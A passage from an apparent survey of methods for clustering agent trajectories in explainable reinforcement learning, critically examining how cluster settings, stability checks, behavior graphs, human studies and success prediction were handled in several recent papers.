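Most of the studies so far report clusters for only one combination of settings. Where researchers tried more than one, the results often changed. Mountain Car gave 17 clusters without PaCMAP and 42 with it, and VAME's lead over other methods depended on K. Such a change can be harmless if the finer clusters simply subdivide the coarser ones, but it can also mean that the cluster boundaries are artifacts of the method. A few studies report enough about their settings to show, at least partly, which explanation applies.

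### Discrete codes joined into a graph

In *Behaviour Discovery and Attribution for Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, Rishav, Nath and colleagues (2025) look for behaviours in offline data, a fixed set of trajectories recorded in advance. The data came from partly trained agents in three environments: the simulated cheetah HalfCheetah, the game Seaquest, and a small grid with lava and two goals.

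1. A transformer, a kind of neural network that reads sequences, takes in up to 60 consecutive pairs of states and actions. It turns each step into a vector that depends on that step and the ones before it.
2. Vector quantisation then assigns each vector a code from a learned list.
3. A second network predicts the next states from the codes. Training reduces its errors, so the codes keep information about where the agent is heading.
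4. Each code becomes a node in a graph, and the links between codes have weights.
5. Spectral clustering divides the graph into groups of codes, with the eigenvalue-gap rule choosing K. Each step of a trajectory gets the label of its code's group.

The graph makes up for a weakness of the codes. Because each vector also reflects earlier steps, one behaviour can get several codes, depending on what came before it. The graph should merge those codes again. The weight of the link from code i to code j is

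wᵢⱼ = Count(cᵢ → cⱼ) + λ‖cᵢ − cⱼ‖²,

where Count is the normalised frequency with which j follows i, and λ sets the influence of the distance between the two codes.

According to the text of the March 2025 preprint, the distance term groups similar codes together, but the printed formula does the opposite. It gives more distant codes a larger weight, which spectral clustering treats as higher similarity. Suppose codes A and B are nearly identical (squared distance 0.1) and follow each other half the time, while C is far from A (squared distance 4) and never occurs next to it. With λ = 0.4, adding the weights in both directions gives A and B a similarity of 1.08 and A and C a similarity of 3.2, so the algorithm would sooner group A with C. Replacing the squared distance with exp(−‖cᵢ − cⱼ‖²) would correct this, giving 1.72 for A and B and 0.01 for A and C.

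This may be an error only in the printed formula, and the public code should show which version produced the results. A program that did add the distances could still give sensible clusters. Adding the same amount to every pair's weight doesn't change the eigenvectors of the graph's Laplacian, so the sign hardly matters if the codes are all about equally far apart. It matters most when some codes are near-duplicates, which the distance term was meant to handle.

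### Settings chosen for readability

Rishav and colleagues had to choose two main settings, the number of codes and λ. For the grid, they tried 16, 32, 64 and 128 codes. The prediction error was nearly the same for all four, but the share of codes in use fell as the number of codes increased, so they chose 16. That choice is reasonable, and it doesn't depend on what the clusters look like.

They chose λ differently, tuning it separately for each environment to get clusters that people could interpret. They acknowledge that other values might also give clusters that show some form of behaviour. For the grid, they took the value that gave the most clusters and the most distinct ones.

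| Environment | Codes | λ | Clusters | Labels that overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | 128 | 0.7 | 10 | three kinds of bounding |
| Grid with lava | 16 | 0.4 | 12 | five mention exploration, two are "transition stage" |
| Seaquest | 128 | 0.6 | 10 | three are "exploration variety" |

Because λ was chosen by how readable the clusters were, their readability is not evidence that the method recovers the agent's behaviours. The three values of λ also can't be compared with one another. Doubling the length of every code vector in one environment would make the squared distances four times as large, and the same λ would then have four times the effect.

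The grid result also involved little grouping. The graph divided 16 codes into 12 clusters, so at least eight clusters contain only one code. The clusters mostly reflect how the quantisation step divided the data, and a list of 32 codes might well have produced different ones.

Rishav and colleagues attribute the repeated exploration clusters to the data, since partly trained agents still explore a lot. This plausibly explains why exploration takes up many time steps, but not why it falls into several clusters. The method may have divided one behaviour into several parts.

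The cluster labels are uncertain. One HalfCheetah cluster is labelled "running on hind legs" in the list of behaviours, but the caption of a sample sequence describes it as running on the front legs. One grid cluster is labelled "stuck at obstacle/wall" in the list, but the discussion of limitations uses it as an example of a cluster whose meaning is hard to verify by eye. Another HalfCheetah cluster contains the "initial states of sequence". It probably exists because the transformer has no earlier steps as input at the start of a sequence, not because of how the cheetah moves.

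An analyst could check the repeated clusters using the second half of the method, in which Rishav and colleagues train a separate network to imitate the agent's actions in each cluster. They then attribute a new action to the cluster whose network predicts it most closely, using squared error for continuous actions and cross-entropy for discrete ones. The analyst could test the network for each of two exploration clusters on held-out steps from the other. If both networks predict those steps as well as the cluster's own network does, the agent follows the same rule in both clusters and the split adds nothing. Worse predictions would be harder to interpret, because they might only mean that the network wasn't trained on similar states.

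The attribution rule always assigns an action to one cluster, however narrow the margin. Suppose the policy would move right with probability 0.7 and fire with probability 0.3. If one cluster's network predicts exactly these probabilities, its cross-entropy is 0.61. If another's predicts 0.6 and 0.4, its cross-entropy is 0.63. The rule attributes the action to the first cluster, although a single step hardly distinguishes the two. Such close results are probably common with three exploration clusters in Seaquest, so a slightly different λ could change many explanations without any change in the agent.

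In the published version, which covers four environments, Rishav and colleagues report that their method does better on fidelity, human preference and cluster coherence than methods that attribute decisions to whole trajectories. This supports explaining actions by segments, but it doesn't show whether other clustering settings would have produced different segments.

### Three cut heights in five environments

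In their testing study, He and colleagues report clusters at three thresholds, each a fraction of the largest merging distance. Besides the pole-balancing and Mountain Car tasks, the study covers Acrobot (a two-link pendulum that the agent has to swing up to a target height), Hopper (a one-legged robot) and Walker2D (a two-legged robot). The clustered trajectories all began at faulty starts, which are those from which a second agent earned a higher return. The table gives averages over five runs.

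| Environment | Faulty starts | Clusters at 0.10 | Clusters at 0.20 | Clusters at 0.30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CartPole (pole balancing) | 106 | 100 | 25 | 4 |
| Mountain Car | 3,752 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| Acrobot | 5,450 | 279 | 131 | 55 |
| Hopper | 1,739 | 1,030 | 94 | 57 |
| Walker2D | 1,543 | 1,506 | 1,111 | 445 |

He and colleagues conclude that higher-dimensional environments such as Walker2D have hundreds of distinct behavioural patterns. The second column makes this doubtful. At a threshold of 0.10, Walker2D has almost as many clusters as trajectories, so at least 1,468 of its 1,506 clusters must contain a single trajectory, and a behaviour that appears only once isn't recurring. At 0.20, at least 679 of the 1,111 clusters contain a single trajectory. The pole-balancing result at 0.10 has the same problem, with 100 clusters for 106 trajectories.

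When most clusters have one member, the number of clusters depends on how long the researchers kept testing. Each run lasted two hours, and a four-hour run would probably have produced nearly twice as many "patterns" in Walker2D. Ecologists counting species face a similar problem, so they plot the number of species found against the number of animals caught. If the curve levels off, the count is close to complete. Plotting the number of clusters against the number of trajectories would show whether an agent has a limited repertoire at a given threshold. It would also help to report only clusters with, say, five or more trajectories, along with the share of all trajectories they cover.

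In Mountain Car, by contrast, all five runs at 0.30 gave three clusters, which held about 1,250 trajectories each on average. This is probably because the car makes a whole number of swings before it reaches the goal. DTW can stretch or shorten a swing, but it can't remove one, because it has to match every step of both trajectories. Episodes with two swings would then be far from episodes with three, with no episodes in between. If counting the swings in each trajectory showed that the clusters match the number of swings, they would reflect a real division in how the car behaves.

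Hopper falls between these extremes. Its count drops by a factor of 11 between 0.10 and 0.20 but by less than half between 0.20 and 0.30, so most merges join trajectories that differ only slightly. Walker2D's count is still falling quickly at 0.30, and none of the three thresholds is a natural stopping point.

### Two clusters or three in a language model

Reinforcement learning is also used to train language models, where each action is choosing the next token (a word or part of a word). In *Diagnosing Unsupervised RL for Compressing Mathematical Reasoning*, Zhang, Cheng and Chu (2026) trained four models on mathematics problems with rewards that did not depend on whether the answer was right. One reward penalised long answers, and the other penalised an answer's total entropy, which is the sum of the model's uncertainty at each token.

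Both rewards usually helped at first. With the entropy penalty, the share of Qwen3-8B's answers that hit the length limit before finishing fell from 98% to 59%, and accuracy on a set of competition problems rose from 1% to 34%. But accuracy collapsed with further training. Zhang and colleagues used clustering to describe what changed during training.

Their time series run over training instead of over an episode. Each series follows one token in the answers to one problem, such as "therefore" in problem 12. Every five training steps, it records the model's average uncertainty at that token, if the token appears. They compared the series by DTW and grouped them with a form of K-means adapted to it, trying K from 2 to 5.

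For Qwen3-8B with the entropy penalty, the silhouette score was highest at K = 2, while the elbow rule gave K = 3. The results were almost the same for the evenly spaced strand of time steps, which has no clusters, so a smooth range of entropy levels would produce results like these. The cluster centres are also consistent with a smooth range, because they were roughly horizontal for much of training. The groups therefore mainly sort tokens by how uncertain the model was, and an analyst could probably reproduce them by dividing the range of average entropies at one or two points.

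Zhang and colleagues named the three groups after looking at typical tokens. They called the low-entropy group, which had more arithmetic and formatting, "Execution"; the middle group, which had more transition words, "Logic"; and the high-entropy group, which had more words of planning and doubt, "Thinking". They present the names as later interpretations and don't use them in the rest of the analysis. This is wise, because the entropy after "2 + 3 =" would be low whatever kind of process produced the sum. To test the names, someone could ask people to sort tokens into the three categories without seeing the entropies, then check how often their choices match the clusters.

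The study handles the choice of K well, because it tests whether the main conclusion changes with K. Each answer becomes a point with one coordinate per group, equal to the average entropy of the answer's tokens in that group. The study measures how fast the smallest convex shape enclosing every point seen so far in training grows. Growth surged around the collapse for both K = 2 and K = 3. At the peak, a median of 47% of answers lay outside the earlier shape, so the surge wasn't caused by a few odd answers.

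The timing of the surge also changed little when some answers were left out. Across 16 combinations of model, reward and K, removing the most extreme 5% or 10% of answers did not move the peak in 14 cases and moved it by at most five steps in the others. In 100 random draws of half the answers, at least 99% of the peaks stayed within ten steps in every combination. But these checks kept the original groups fixed, and the clustering ran from only one random start, so the results do not show whether another run or another sample of tokens would produce the same groups.

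Agreement between K = 2 and K = 3 is also a weak test, since both divide tokens by entropy level. A stronger test would use K = 1, which measures how the range of average entropy grows. If the surge appeared at the same step, the collapse would be visible in plain entropy without clustering. In any case, the surge gave no advance warning of the collapse, since it coincided with the drop in accuracy in most runs and followed it in the rest.

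### Removing clusters of training data

Before this work on segments, Deshmukh, Dasgupta and colleagues (*Explaining RL Decisions with Trajectories*, 2023) used clusters to ask which training data a decision depends on. Their method encodes each training trajectory as a vector and clusters the vectors. For each cluster, it then trains a new policy on all the data except that cluster. If leaving out a cluster changes the action chosen in a given state, that cluster is a candidate explanation for the original action. When there are several candidates, the method picks the one whose removal least changes the encoding of the whole data set.

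Retraining is a stronger kind of attribution than the method Rishav and colleagues use, because it tests whether the data made a difference. Their method finds the behaviour that an action resembles. Rishav and colleagues object that a whole trajectory usually contains several behaviours, so a cluster of trajectories is a vague explanation. Because many offline methods learn from single transitions, a researcher could combine the two ideas by deleting only the segments in one behaviour cluster, retraining, and seeing which decisions change.

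Using more clusters can hide the influence of training trajectories on a decision instead of locating it more precisely. Suppose 20 of 100 trajectories teach the agent to go around the lava, and any ten of them would be enough. If all 20 are in one cluster, retraining without it changes the agent's decision near the lava, and the decision is attributed to that cluster. If a finer clustering splits them into two groups of ten, retraining without one group leaves the other to teach the same behaviour. The decision then doesn't change, and it is attributed to neither group.

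Retraining also adds noise, because a new random seed alone can change what an agent does, as it did for the simulated cheetahs. An action may therefore change for reasons unrelated to the missing data. The natural controls are to retrain with nothing removed and to retrain with the same number of trajectories removed at random.

In 2024, Abdel Sadek, Nulli and colleagues published a reproducibility study of this method. The original code was only partly available and covered one environment, a gridworld, so they rebuilt the others themselves. They tested four claims:

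- training on fewer trajectories lowers the estimated value of the initial state;
- trajectories in the same cluster share high-level patterns;
- trajectories far from the agent's current situation can influence its decision;
- people can correctly identify the trajectories to which the method attributes a decision.

They found partial support for the first three claims. They tested the claim about shared patterns with other encoders and clustering algorithms. For the claim about distant trajectories, they added a numerical measure, because the original evidence came mostly from looking at examples. They couldn't support the claim about human judgement, because the original experiments with people were too limited. That claim remains open, because those experiments don't show that people fail at the task either.

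Some of the claims depend on the clustering more than others. Removing training data tends to lower an agent's estimated value no matter which data is removed, so the first claim would probably hold for random groups too. Changing the encoder most directly tests the claim about shared patterns. But two encoders could both produce groups that look coherent while dividing the trajectories quite differently. To rule this out, the researchers would have to compare which trajectories each encoder groups together.

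The last two claims are also in tension. People asked to guess which past trajectories explain a decision will probably choose ones that pass nearby. If distant trajectories often matter, people should guess badly in those cases, so a proper human study would need to report results for near and distant attributions separately.

### Telling a choice of detail from an arbitrary result

If the clusters from a finer setting fit inside the coarser ones, the finer setting just adds detail. In Mountain Car, "backs up the left slope" might divide into "starts to back up" and "slows near the top". The coarse and fine descriptions can both be correct, and the analyst can use whichever suits the question. The result is more arbitrary if the finer setting moves the boundaries between the coarser clusters, for example by grouping "slows near the top" with the charge to the right.

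Homogeneity, one of the scores from the VAME comparison, can measure this if the coarse clusters replace the human labels. It is then 100% when every fine cluster fits inside a coarse one. An evenly spaced strand gives a baseline of 67%, because K-means cuts it into halves for K = 2 and thirds for K = 3, and the middle third straddles the border between the halves. Reporting homogeneity for the two and three entropy groups would show how closely the three groups subdivide the two. The test is useless for hierarchical clustering, because clusters cut from the same tree always fit inside one another. The nesting of He and colleagues' clusters at 0.10, 0.20 and 0.30 is therefore no evidence that they are real.

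The easiest check is to repeat the clustering with different random seeds and measure how well the runs agree. *Policy-Based Trajectory Clustering in Offline Reinforcement Learning* used normalised mutual information to compare clusters with the true policies, and the same measure works equally well for comparing two runs.

Repeating the clustering with different random seeds is a good way to find arbitrary cluster borders. For example, a running robot's posture traces a loop, and if the points on the loop are evenly spaced, K-means with K = 3 cuts it into three equal arcs. Every rotation of the cuts fits equally well, so where they fall depends on the random start. Two runs whose cuts differ by half an arc have a normalised mutual information of only 0.37. The stride is a real recurring behaviour, but if the arcs were given names such as "push-off" and "landing", those names would describe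 different parts of the stride in each run.

A clustering that stays the same across random seeds can still be an artefact, or a wrong explanation that happens to fit the data. For example, K-means with K = 2 splits an evenly spaced strand of points in the middle from almost any start, even though the cut is arbitrary. In the experiment with four numbered balls, almost every run grouped the trajectories by position instead of by ball.

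Researchers should also state which seed they changed. Changing the seed for t-SNE or K-means tests the analysis. If they retrain with a new seed, they get a different agent that may behave differently, so disagreement between the clusterings isn't evidence against the method.

Resampling tests whether the clusters depend on the particular episodes in the record. The analyst randomly divides the episodes into two halves, clusters each half separately, uses each result to label a third set of episodes, and measures how well the two sets of labels agree. The analyst should divide whole episodes, not time steps. Otherwise nearly every step in one half has an almost identical neighbour in the other, and even poor clusters will look stable. The analyst should also repeat every stage that used the data, including the choice of λ or K, separately for each half. The checks on the entropy groups did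 not do this, because they resampled the answers but kept the same groups.

A featureless strand can pass both tests, so a stability score, like a silhouette score, needs a baseline. Smooth surrogate records can provide one.

Agreement between methods is stronger evidence when the methods have different weaknesses. Two algorithms that both work on the same t-SNE map may agree because both follow false gaps in the map. Matching cluster counts are even weaker evidence. For Walker2D, He and colleagues clustered trajectories and also counted distinct faults by dividing each dimension of the starting state into five intervals and counting the occupied cells. This gave 1,508 distinct faults, almost the same as the 1,506 clusters at a threshold of 0.10. But with a dozen or more dimensions, the grid has over 200 million cells, so nearly every fault falls in its own cell, just as nearly every trajectory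 forms its own cluster. Normalised mutual information would also be close to 1, as it is for any two clusterings of mostly single items. For such data, it is better to compare the number of trajectory pairs that both methods group together with the number expected by chance.

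## Tests against task outcomes and human judgement

Stability checks show whether an analyst would get the same clusters again, but not whether the clusters are useful. To test that, researchers have asked people to make decisions with the help of clusters, and have used them to predict whether an episode will succeed.

### Building a behavior graph

The most complete attempt so far is Bauer and colleagues' behavior graph, which compresses many recorded episodes of a robot at work into one diagram.

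1. Pass each time step through the part of the policy network that processes observations, and keep the output vector.
2. Average these vectors over a sliding window to reduce noise.
3. Reduce the windows from all episodes together with UMAP, then cluster them with K-means.
4. Merge consecutive windows in the same cluster into one segment, so that an episode becomes a short sequence such as A, B, D.
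5. Draw an arrow from each cluster to every cluster that came directly after it, and label the arrow with the share of departures that went that way. Extra nodes mark the start, success and failure.
6. Have a vision-language model caption each cluster, then check the captions against one another and correct them.

A node's size shows how many episodes visited it, and its colour shows how many of those episodes succeeded. Clicking on a node opens the corresponding videos.

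Step 2 averages the vectors in each window, so the clusters can't depend on the order of movement within it. Reaching towards a shelf and pulling back from it would give nearly the same average unless the vector for a single time step already contains information about motion. A caption can still mention a movement, because the captioning model receives several images from each segment.

The robots learned their policies largely by imitating human demonstrations rather than by maximising a reward. The same method of building graphs works for reinforcement learning almost unchanged, since it needs only trajectories, vectors and a success-or-failure label. For a task with a graded score, each node could show the average return. Similar graphs began in reinforcement learning, with the Atari models and the Abstract Policy Graphs in *Generation of Policy-Level Explanations for Reinforcement Learning*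 (Topin and Veloso, 2019). Abstract Policy Graphs group states in which an agent acts similarly.

The results may carry over less well to policies trained by reward. People demonstrating a task tend to work in recognisable stages, such as grasping a bowl and then placing it, and a policy that copies them will probably work in the same stages. A policy trained by reward has less reason to divide its work into stages people would recognise.

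### A path that no episode took

The arrows in a behavior graph rely on the Markov assumption that the next step depends only on the current cluster. Bauer and colleagues acknowledge that this may not hold. Suppose two episodes go through A, then B, and succeed, while two others go through C, then B, and fail. Half the episodes start with A, A always leads to B, and B leads to failure half the time. The graph therefore gives the path A, B, failure a probability of 0.5 × 1 × 0.5 = 0.25, although no episode followed it.

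| Path | Episodes | Probability in the graph | Probability in a prefix tree |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, success | 2 | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| A, B, failure | 0 | 0.25 | 0 |
| C, B, success | 0 | 0.25 | 0 |
| C, B, failure | 2 | 0.25 | 0.5 |

If A is a firm grasp, C is a loose grasp and B is carrying the bowl, the graph shows carrying as a step that fails half the time. Someone might then collect more demonstrations of carrying, when the problem is the grasp. The example also suggests that cluster B is too coarse. A policy without memory has no record of whether A or C came before, so the difference in outcome must come from something in the physical situation during B, such as the loose grip, that the cluster doesn't capture.

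A prefix tree avoids the false path by giving every distinct history its own node. "B after A" and "B after C" become separate nodes, with success rates of 100% and 0%. However, the tree can be much larger than the graph. A graph with 10 clusters has at most 13 nodes, but there are 10 × 9 × 9 × 9 = 7,290 possible sequences of four clusters without immediate repeats. A tree built from recorded episodes can't have more complete branches than episodes, but each branch may contain only a few episodes.

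To keep trees readable, Bauer and colleagues by default hide branches that fewer than 2% of episodes followed. In a record of 60 episodes, this hides every route that only one episode (1.7%) took, including a failure that happened once. Hiding nodes in an ordinary graph can mislead in another way. *A practitioner's guide to process mining* (van der Aalst, 2019) gives an example using the same kind of graph, drawn from business records. In it, 500 cases go from a to b to c in two days, and another 500 go straight from a to c in ten. Many commercial tools hide b by deleting its arrows, which makes it look as if c follows a only half the time, after ten days. In fact c always follows a, after six days on average.

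An analyst can test whether the longer history matters. *When is a Network a Network?* (Scholtes, 2017) compares how probable the recorded paths are under models that look back one step, two steps and so on, and accepts a longer memory only if the improvement is larger than chance would explain. Four episodes are too few for this test. Two successes and two failures would match A and C perfectly by chance one time in three, while ten of each would do so about once in 92,000.

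For some agents, a model may only need to look back one action. In *Automata from Agent Traces*, Cho, Cardenoso Fernandez and colleagues (2026) built graphs from the records of language-model agents, with one node for each type of action, such as "search" or "edit". Looking back two actions instead of one made their predictions of failure slightly worse on average. They also found that an older method, which produced between 382 and 59,510 nodes, predicted the next action worse than using each action's overall frequency, because most nodes had too few visits for reliable estimates.

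### Eighteen people choosing training data

Bauer and colleagues tested whether the graphs help people by asking 18 participants to decide which new demonstrations to collect for a robot arm. The study used three real-world tasks (setting a table, preparing a tray and cooking), each with 60 recorded episodes. In the table task, for example, participants chose the position of a milk carton in the new demonstrations.

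The best feature of this study is that it tested every option. For each one, the researchers had already collected 30 demonstrations, retrained the policy on them and measured its success rate. They scored each choice by its regret, the gap in success rate between the best option and the chosen one.

Participants analysed one task with a behavior graph and another with a video browser, which showed six episodes at a time and could filter them by success or failure. They could use either display for the third task, and 16 of the 18 chose the graph. The table gives averages adjusted for task, order and experience. The first three rows are ratings from 0 to 100, and the last is in percentage points.

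| Measure | Graph | Videos | Difference (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perceived time pressure | 38.7 | 64.8 | −26.1 (−38.4 to −14.0) |
| Effort | 38.1 | 61.0 | −22.9 (−37.7 to −7.8) |
| Confidence in the choice | 61.3 | 58.8 | +2.5 (−9.8 to +15.5) |
| Regret | 7.9 | 7.0 | +0.9 (−6.1 to +8.5) |

Participants clearly found the graph easier to use, although their ratings of time pressure don't measure how many minutes it saved. The result on decision quality is much less certain. Bauer and colleagues conclude that the graph loses negligible information compared with video, but the interval for regret is wide, ranging from the graph removing most of the regret to more than doubling it. In the cooking task, none of the options made a significant difference to the robot's success, so the choices there reveal little about the quality of anyone's analysis.

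It is also unclear how much the clusters contributed. The graph had captions, success rates and a way to jump to the relevant moment in a video, while the browser had only a filter. A fairer comparison would use a display with all these features but cut each episode into equal blocks of time. If participants found that display just as easy and chose just as well, the clustering would have added little.

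The decision has no exact counterpart in reinforcement learning, where agents generate their own experience. The nearest equivalent is probably choosing which starting states an agent should practise from more. A researcher could run the same experiment by retraining the agent from each candidate set of starting states and measuring its return.

### Progress scores that favour a single cluster

Bauer and colleagues also used the clusters to estimate how far an episode has progressed. Each cluster accounts for as much of the total progress as the average share of time that successful episodes spend in it, and progress rises steadily within each segment. If successful episodes spend on average 40% of their time in cluster A and then 60% in cluster B, progress goes from 0 to 0.4 during A and from 0.4 to 1 during B.

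Bauer and colleagues tested their progress estimates on 43 datasets from simulated and real robots. For a successful episode, correct progress was defined as rising linearly with time, reaching 0.5 halfway through. The estimates had an average rank correlation of 0.945 with the true time order and an average error of 0.072. A small neural network trained on the same vectors had a correlation of 0.769 and an error of 0.155. Bauer and colleagues take this as a sign that the graph's structure helps.

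The method estimates progress within a segment as the fraction of the segment that has elapsed, so it has to know when the segment ends. With one cluster (K = 1), the whole episode is a single segment, and the estimate equals the fraction of the episode that has elapsed. This matches the straight ramp exactly, giving a correlation of 1 and an error of zero. A graph with one cluster contains no information about behaviour, so a high score on these two measures can't be evidence that the clusters are good. Bauer and colleagues note that the method looks ahead and would need changes before it could monitor a running robot.

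They also used a more informative measure, which was how well the progress estimate at the end of each episode predicted whether the episode had succeeded. They scored the predictions by AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen success gets a higher score than a randomly chosen failure, so guessing gives 0.5 and perfect prediction gives 1. A single cluster would score 0.5, because every episode would end at full progress. The graphs averaged 0.802, almost the same as the small network's 0.804 and a little below the 0.824 of Robometer, a model that estimates progress from video.

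The results behind these averages vary widely between datasets. On the real-world datasets, the graphs scored 0.904 and the network 0.782. On MimicGen, a set of simulated tasks, the graphs scored 0.595 and the network 0.742. Since progress always reaches the top of a cluster's range at the end of a segment, the prediction depends only on the cluster in which the episode finishes. It may work well when failed episodes stop at an early stage, and badly when they go through every stage and still fail.

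### The best score and the clearest picture

To see which design choices matter, Bauer and colleagues checked whether the segments matched stages of the three real-world tasks. They had no labelled stages, so they treated each opening or closing of the robot's gripper as a boundary. A segment counted as correct if it and one of these stages overlapped for at least 75% of the total time they covered together. The F1 score combines the share of segments that were correct with the share of stages the method found, with 1 as a perfect score.

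| What the vectors describe | No reduction | PCA | UMAP | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Policy's processed observations | 0.264 | 0.254 | 0.160 | 0.226 |
| Robot's own joints and gripper | 0.093 | 0.120 | 0.182 | 0.132 |
| General image features (DINOv3) | 0.088 | 0.082 | 0.169 | 0.113 |

The policy's own vectors did best on average, but only because of the first two columns. With UMAP, the default for behavior graphs, they scored lowest of the three.

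Bauer and colleagues still prefer UMAP with the policy's vectors because they found those graphs the easiest to read. They also say UMAP performs more consistently than the alternatives. The evidence against UMAP is also inconclusive, since the scores without reduction varied by about 0.1 between only three tasks. Readability is a sensible criterion for a diagram people have to use, but, as with the λ that Rishav and colleagues tuned, it isn't evidence that the groups match anything the robot does.

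All the scores are low, which may be partly because the gripper is used to define the stages. This standard counts moving an empty hand to a shelf and then carefully lining up the fingers as one stage, although many people would call these two behaviours. Bauer and colleagues expect that vision-language models will eventually label stages well and cheaply enough to replace clustering.

### Comparing groups of behaviours

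Clusters can also help people train an agent. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, a person watches pairs of short clips and picks the better one. A network learns to predict these preferences, and its predictions serve as the agent's reward. In *Interactive Groupwise Comparison for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Kompatscher, Shi and colleagues (2025) tried to speed this up by having people compare groups of clips.

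The system measures the distance between clips with dynamic time warping (DTW) and groups them into a tree by hierarchical clustering. The user sees the tree as a ring-shaped chart, selects two branches, watches the clips in each, moves any that don't fit, and says which group is better. The system turns this judgement into preference pairs that include every clip at least once, so groups of four and six clips produce six pairs. It also suggests comparisons for which three copies of the reward network give conflicting predictions.

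Kompatscher and colleagues chose hierarchical clustering after comparing it with clustering on PCA and t-SNE maps. In ten cases with a known reward, the reward varied significantly less within the hierarchical clusters. This is a good test because a person can only judge a group as a whole if its members deserve similar verdicts. Clustering without a map also did better for the policy vectors in the robot study.

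Ten people with experience in reinforcement learning then tried to train a simulated one-legged robot to move to the right. Each participant spent 21 minutes giving feedback with each tool.

| Result | Pairs | Groups |
|---|---|---|
| Preferences that contradicted the true reward | 12.8% | 10.8% |
| Average reward of the trained agent | 648 | 1,043 |
| Sessions with the better agent | 3 | 7 |

Participants also produced 86.7% more preferences with the group tool, partly because one judgement about two groups counts as several preferences. The difference in reward is large but not statistically significant. If each tool were equally likely to do better in a session, a given tool would do better in at least seven of ten sessions about 17% of the time. Participants rated the group tool as more efficient and useful but harder to use, and one who did well with both tools called the group tool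 "more cognitively demanding".

The paper's headline figure, a 69.34% improvement in final reward, comes from simulated users. The simulated user of the group tool chose which groups to compare by looking at their true average rewards. Kompatscher and colleagues justify this by saying that a person exploring the clips could see which were better, but the simulated user knows exactly what a real user has to find through the clusters. When the algorithm chose the groups and every method had the same number of preferences, comparing groups did worse than comparing pairs. So the advantage probably comes from getting more preferences per minute and from people choosing informative comparisons. The experiments don't show how much of this depends on the clustering.

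### Clustered steps of language-model agents

A language-model agent writes an action, such as a search or a database query, and reads the reply. Some of these models are now trained on such tasks with reinforcement learning. In *Divergent Paths*, Gill, Gogia and Guzmán (2026) asked how well an agent's actions and the replies predict whether it will succeed. Clustered steps were one of the representations they tested.

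Three models, DeepSeek-V3.2, Qwen3-Next-80B-Thinking and GPT-5-mini, each ran every task 50 times. A separate text encoder turned each action and each reply into a list of 3,072 numbers, and the two lists joined together described one step. HDBSCAN then clustered all the steps from the runs of one task, with at least five steps per cluster, and the steps it left unassigned formed one extra group. Each run became a sequence of cluster labels, and a simple text classifier learned to predict success from the labels as if they were words.

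They compared this with two alternatives. The simpler one averages the step vectors in each run and fits a standard classifier to the averages. The other, Precog-RM, is a small network trained on many other tasks to place successful runs near one another and away from failures. The table shows AUROC on tasks that Precog-RM was not trained on, averaged here over the three models.

| Tasks | Averaged steps | Clusters visited | Clusters and adjacent pairs | Precog-RM |
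|---|---|---|---|---|
| τ²-Bench (customer service) | 0.910 | 0.899 | 0.901 | 0.935 |
| BFCLv3 (calling software functions) | 0.894 | 0.893 | 0.906 | 0.891 |
| AgentClinic (medical diagnosis) | 0.798 | 0.749 | 0.731 | 0.808 |

Clusters keep much of the information about success but are seldom the best way to use it. Precog-RM scored highest in seven of the nine combinations of model and task set, and clusters scored highest in one. The situations a run had visited mattered most. The order of the clusters added little, and including sequences of up to five clusters lowered the average score on all three task sets.

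The gap between the clusters and Precog-RM is much larger when there are few labelled runs. On τ²-Bench, with one success and one failure to learn from, the clusters scored 0.705 and Precog-RM scored 0.871. With eight of each, the scores were 0.857 and 0.926.

Gill and colleagues also tested whether predictions can support a decision. During reinforcement learning on customer-service tasks, they stopped each run as soon as Precog-RM made a confident prediction of the result, and used that prediction as the reward. One version cut computing by 47.3%, and the trained model then solved 31.9% of test tasks, compared with 35.0% after normal training and 20.8% before any training. Unlike the Atari eject button, which only removed bad games from an average, this experiment measured how early stopping affected the trained model's performance. They did not test the clusters for this purpose.

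### Why prediction is not enough

A cluster may predict success or failure without being a unit that the policy uses. For example, if a robot sometimes drops a bowl, a cluster of moments with the bowl on the floor would predict failure almost perfectly, but it may describe only the state of the world after the mistake.

The language-model results include clusters that predict success without being units of the agent's policy. Gill and colleagues repeated the clustering with only the agent's actions and again with only the environment's replies. In eight of nine combinations, the replies alone predicted success better than the actions alone. The replies depend on what the agent asked for, but a cluster of replies is not a unit of its policy. An untrained version of Precog-RM, with random weights, also predicted success. With four labelled runs of each kind, it scored 0.829, 0.807 and 0.678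 on the three task sets, slightly above the clusters' 0.799, 0.804 and 0.643. Much of the information about success is therefore already in the text vectors, and almost any reasonable summary will preserve some of it.

In *SMARLA*, Zolfagharian, Abdellatif and colleagues (2023) used groups of states to predict safety violations about halfway through an episode. They grouped states by the agent's estimates of future reward for each action, rounded up to multiples of a chosen step. With a step of 10, a state with estimates of 12 and 27 joins one with estimates of 18 and 23, because both pairs round up to 20 and 30. This is a sensible way to predict violations, but like clustering Atari states by value, it can group states that have little in common except the expected reward.

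Predictions can also reflect differences between tasks. Longer runs of coding agents tend to fail more often, but *Failure as a Process* (2026) cites a study of 9,374 runs by Mehtiyev and Assunção in which the relation reversed after they accounted for task difficulty. Task difficulty would also confound predictions from a cluster that appears mainly in long runs. Gill and colleagues avoid this problem by comparing runs of the same task. The environment can shape the clusters too. Cho and colleagues built separate graphs for four language models working on the same tasks. The graphs had nearly the same nodes and shared most of their transitions, which suggests that the tools and tasks largely determine the graph.

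Conversely, a cluster that fails to predict the outcome may still capture a real behaviour pattern. If a Mountain Car agent backs up the left slope in every episode, visiting the "backs up" cluster doesn't help predict which episodes will go well. Luck can also hide the connection between behaviour and outcome. Gill and colleagues took unfinished runs from the medical tasks and had the same model write its final diagnosis ten times for each run. For the three main models, the ten diagnoses were all right or all wrong in only 40–61% of runs, compared with 95% for the newer GPT-5.6-Terra.

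Predicting the agent's next action is more closely tied to the policy than predicting success is. But if a policy has no memory and always takes the same action in the same state, the state already determines the action, so a cluster label can be a convenient summary but cannot improve the prediction. For a recurrent network, an analyst can check whether a cluster of activations predicts the next action better than the current observation does alone. If so, the network is carrying useful information forward. Showing that the agent acts on that information would still require an intervention, just as Remman and Lekkas had to change the car's actions to show that its first choices made it take longer.

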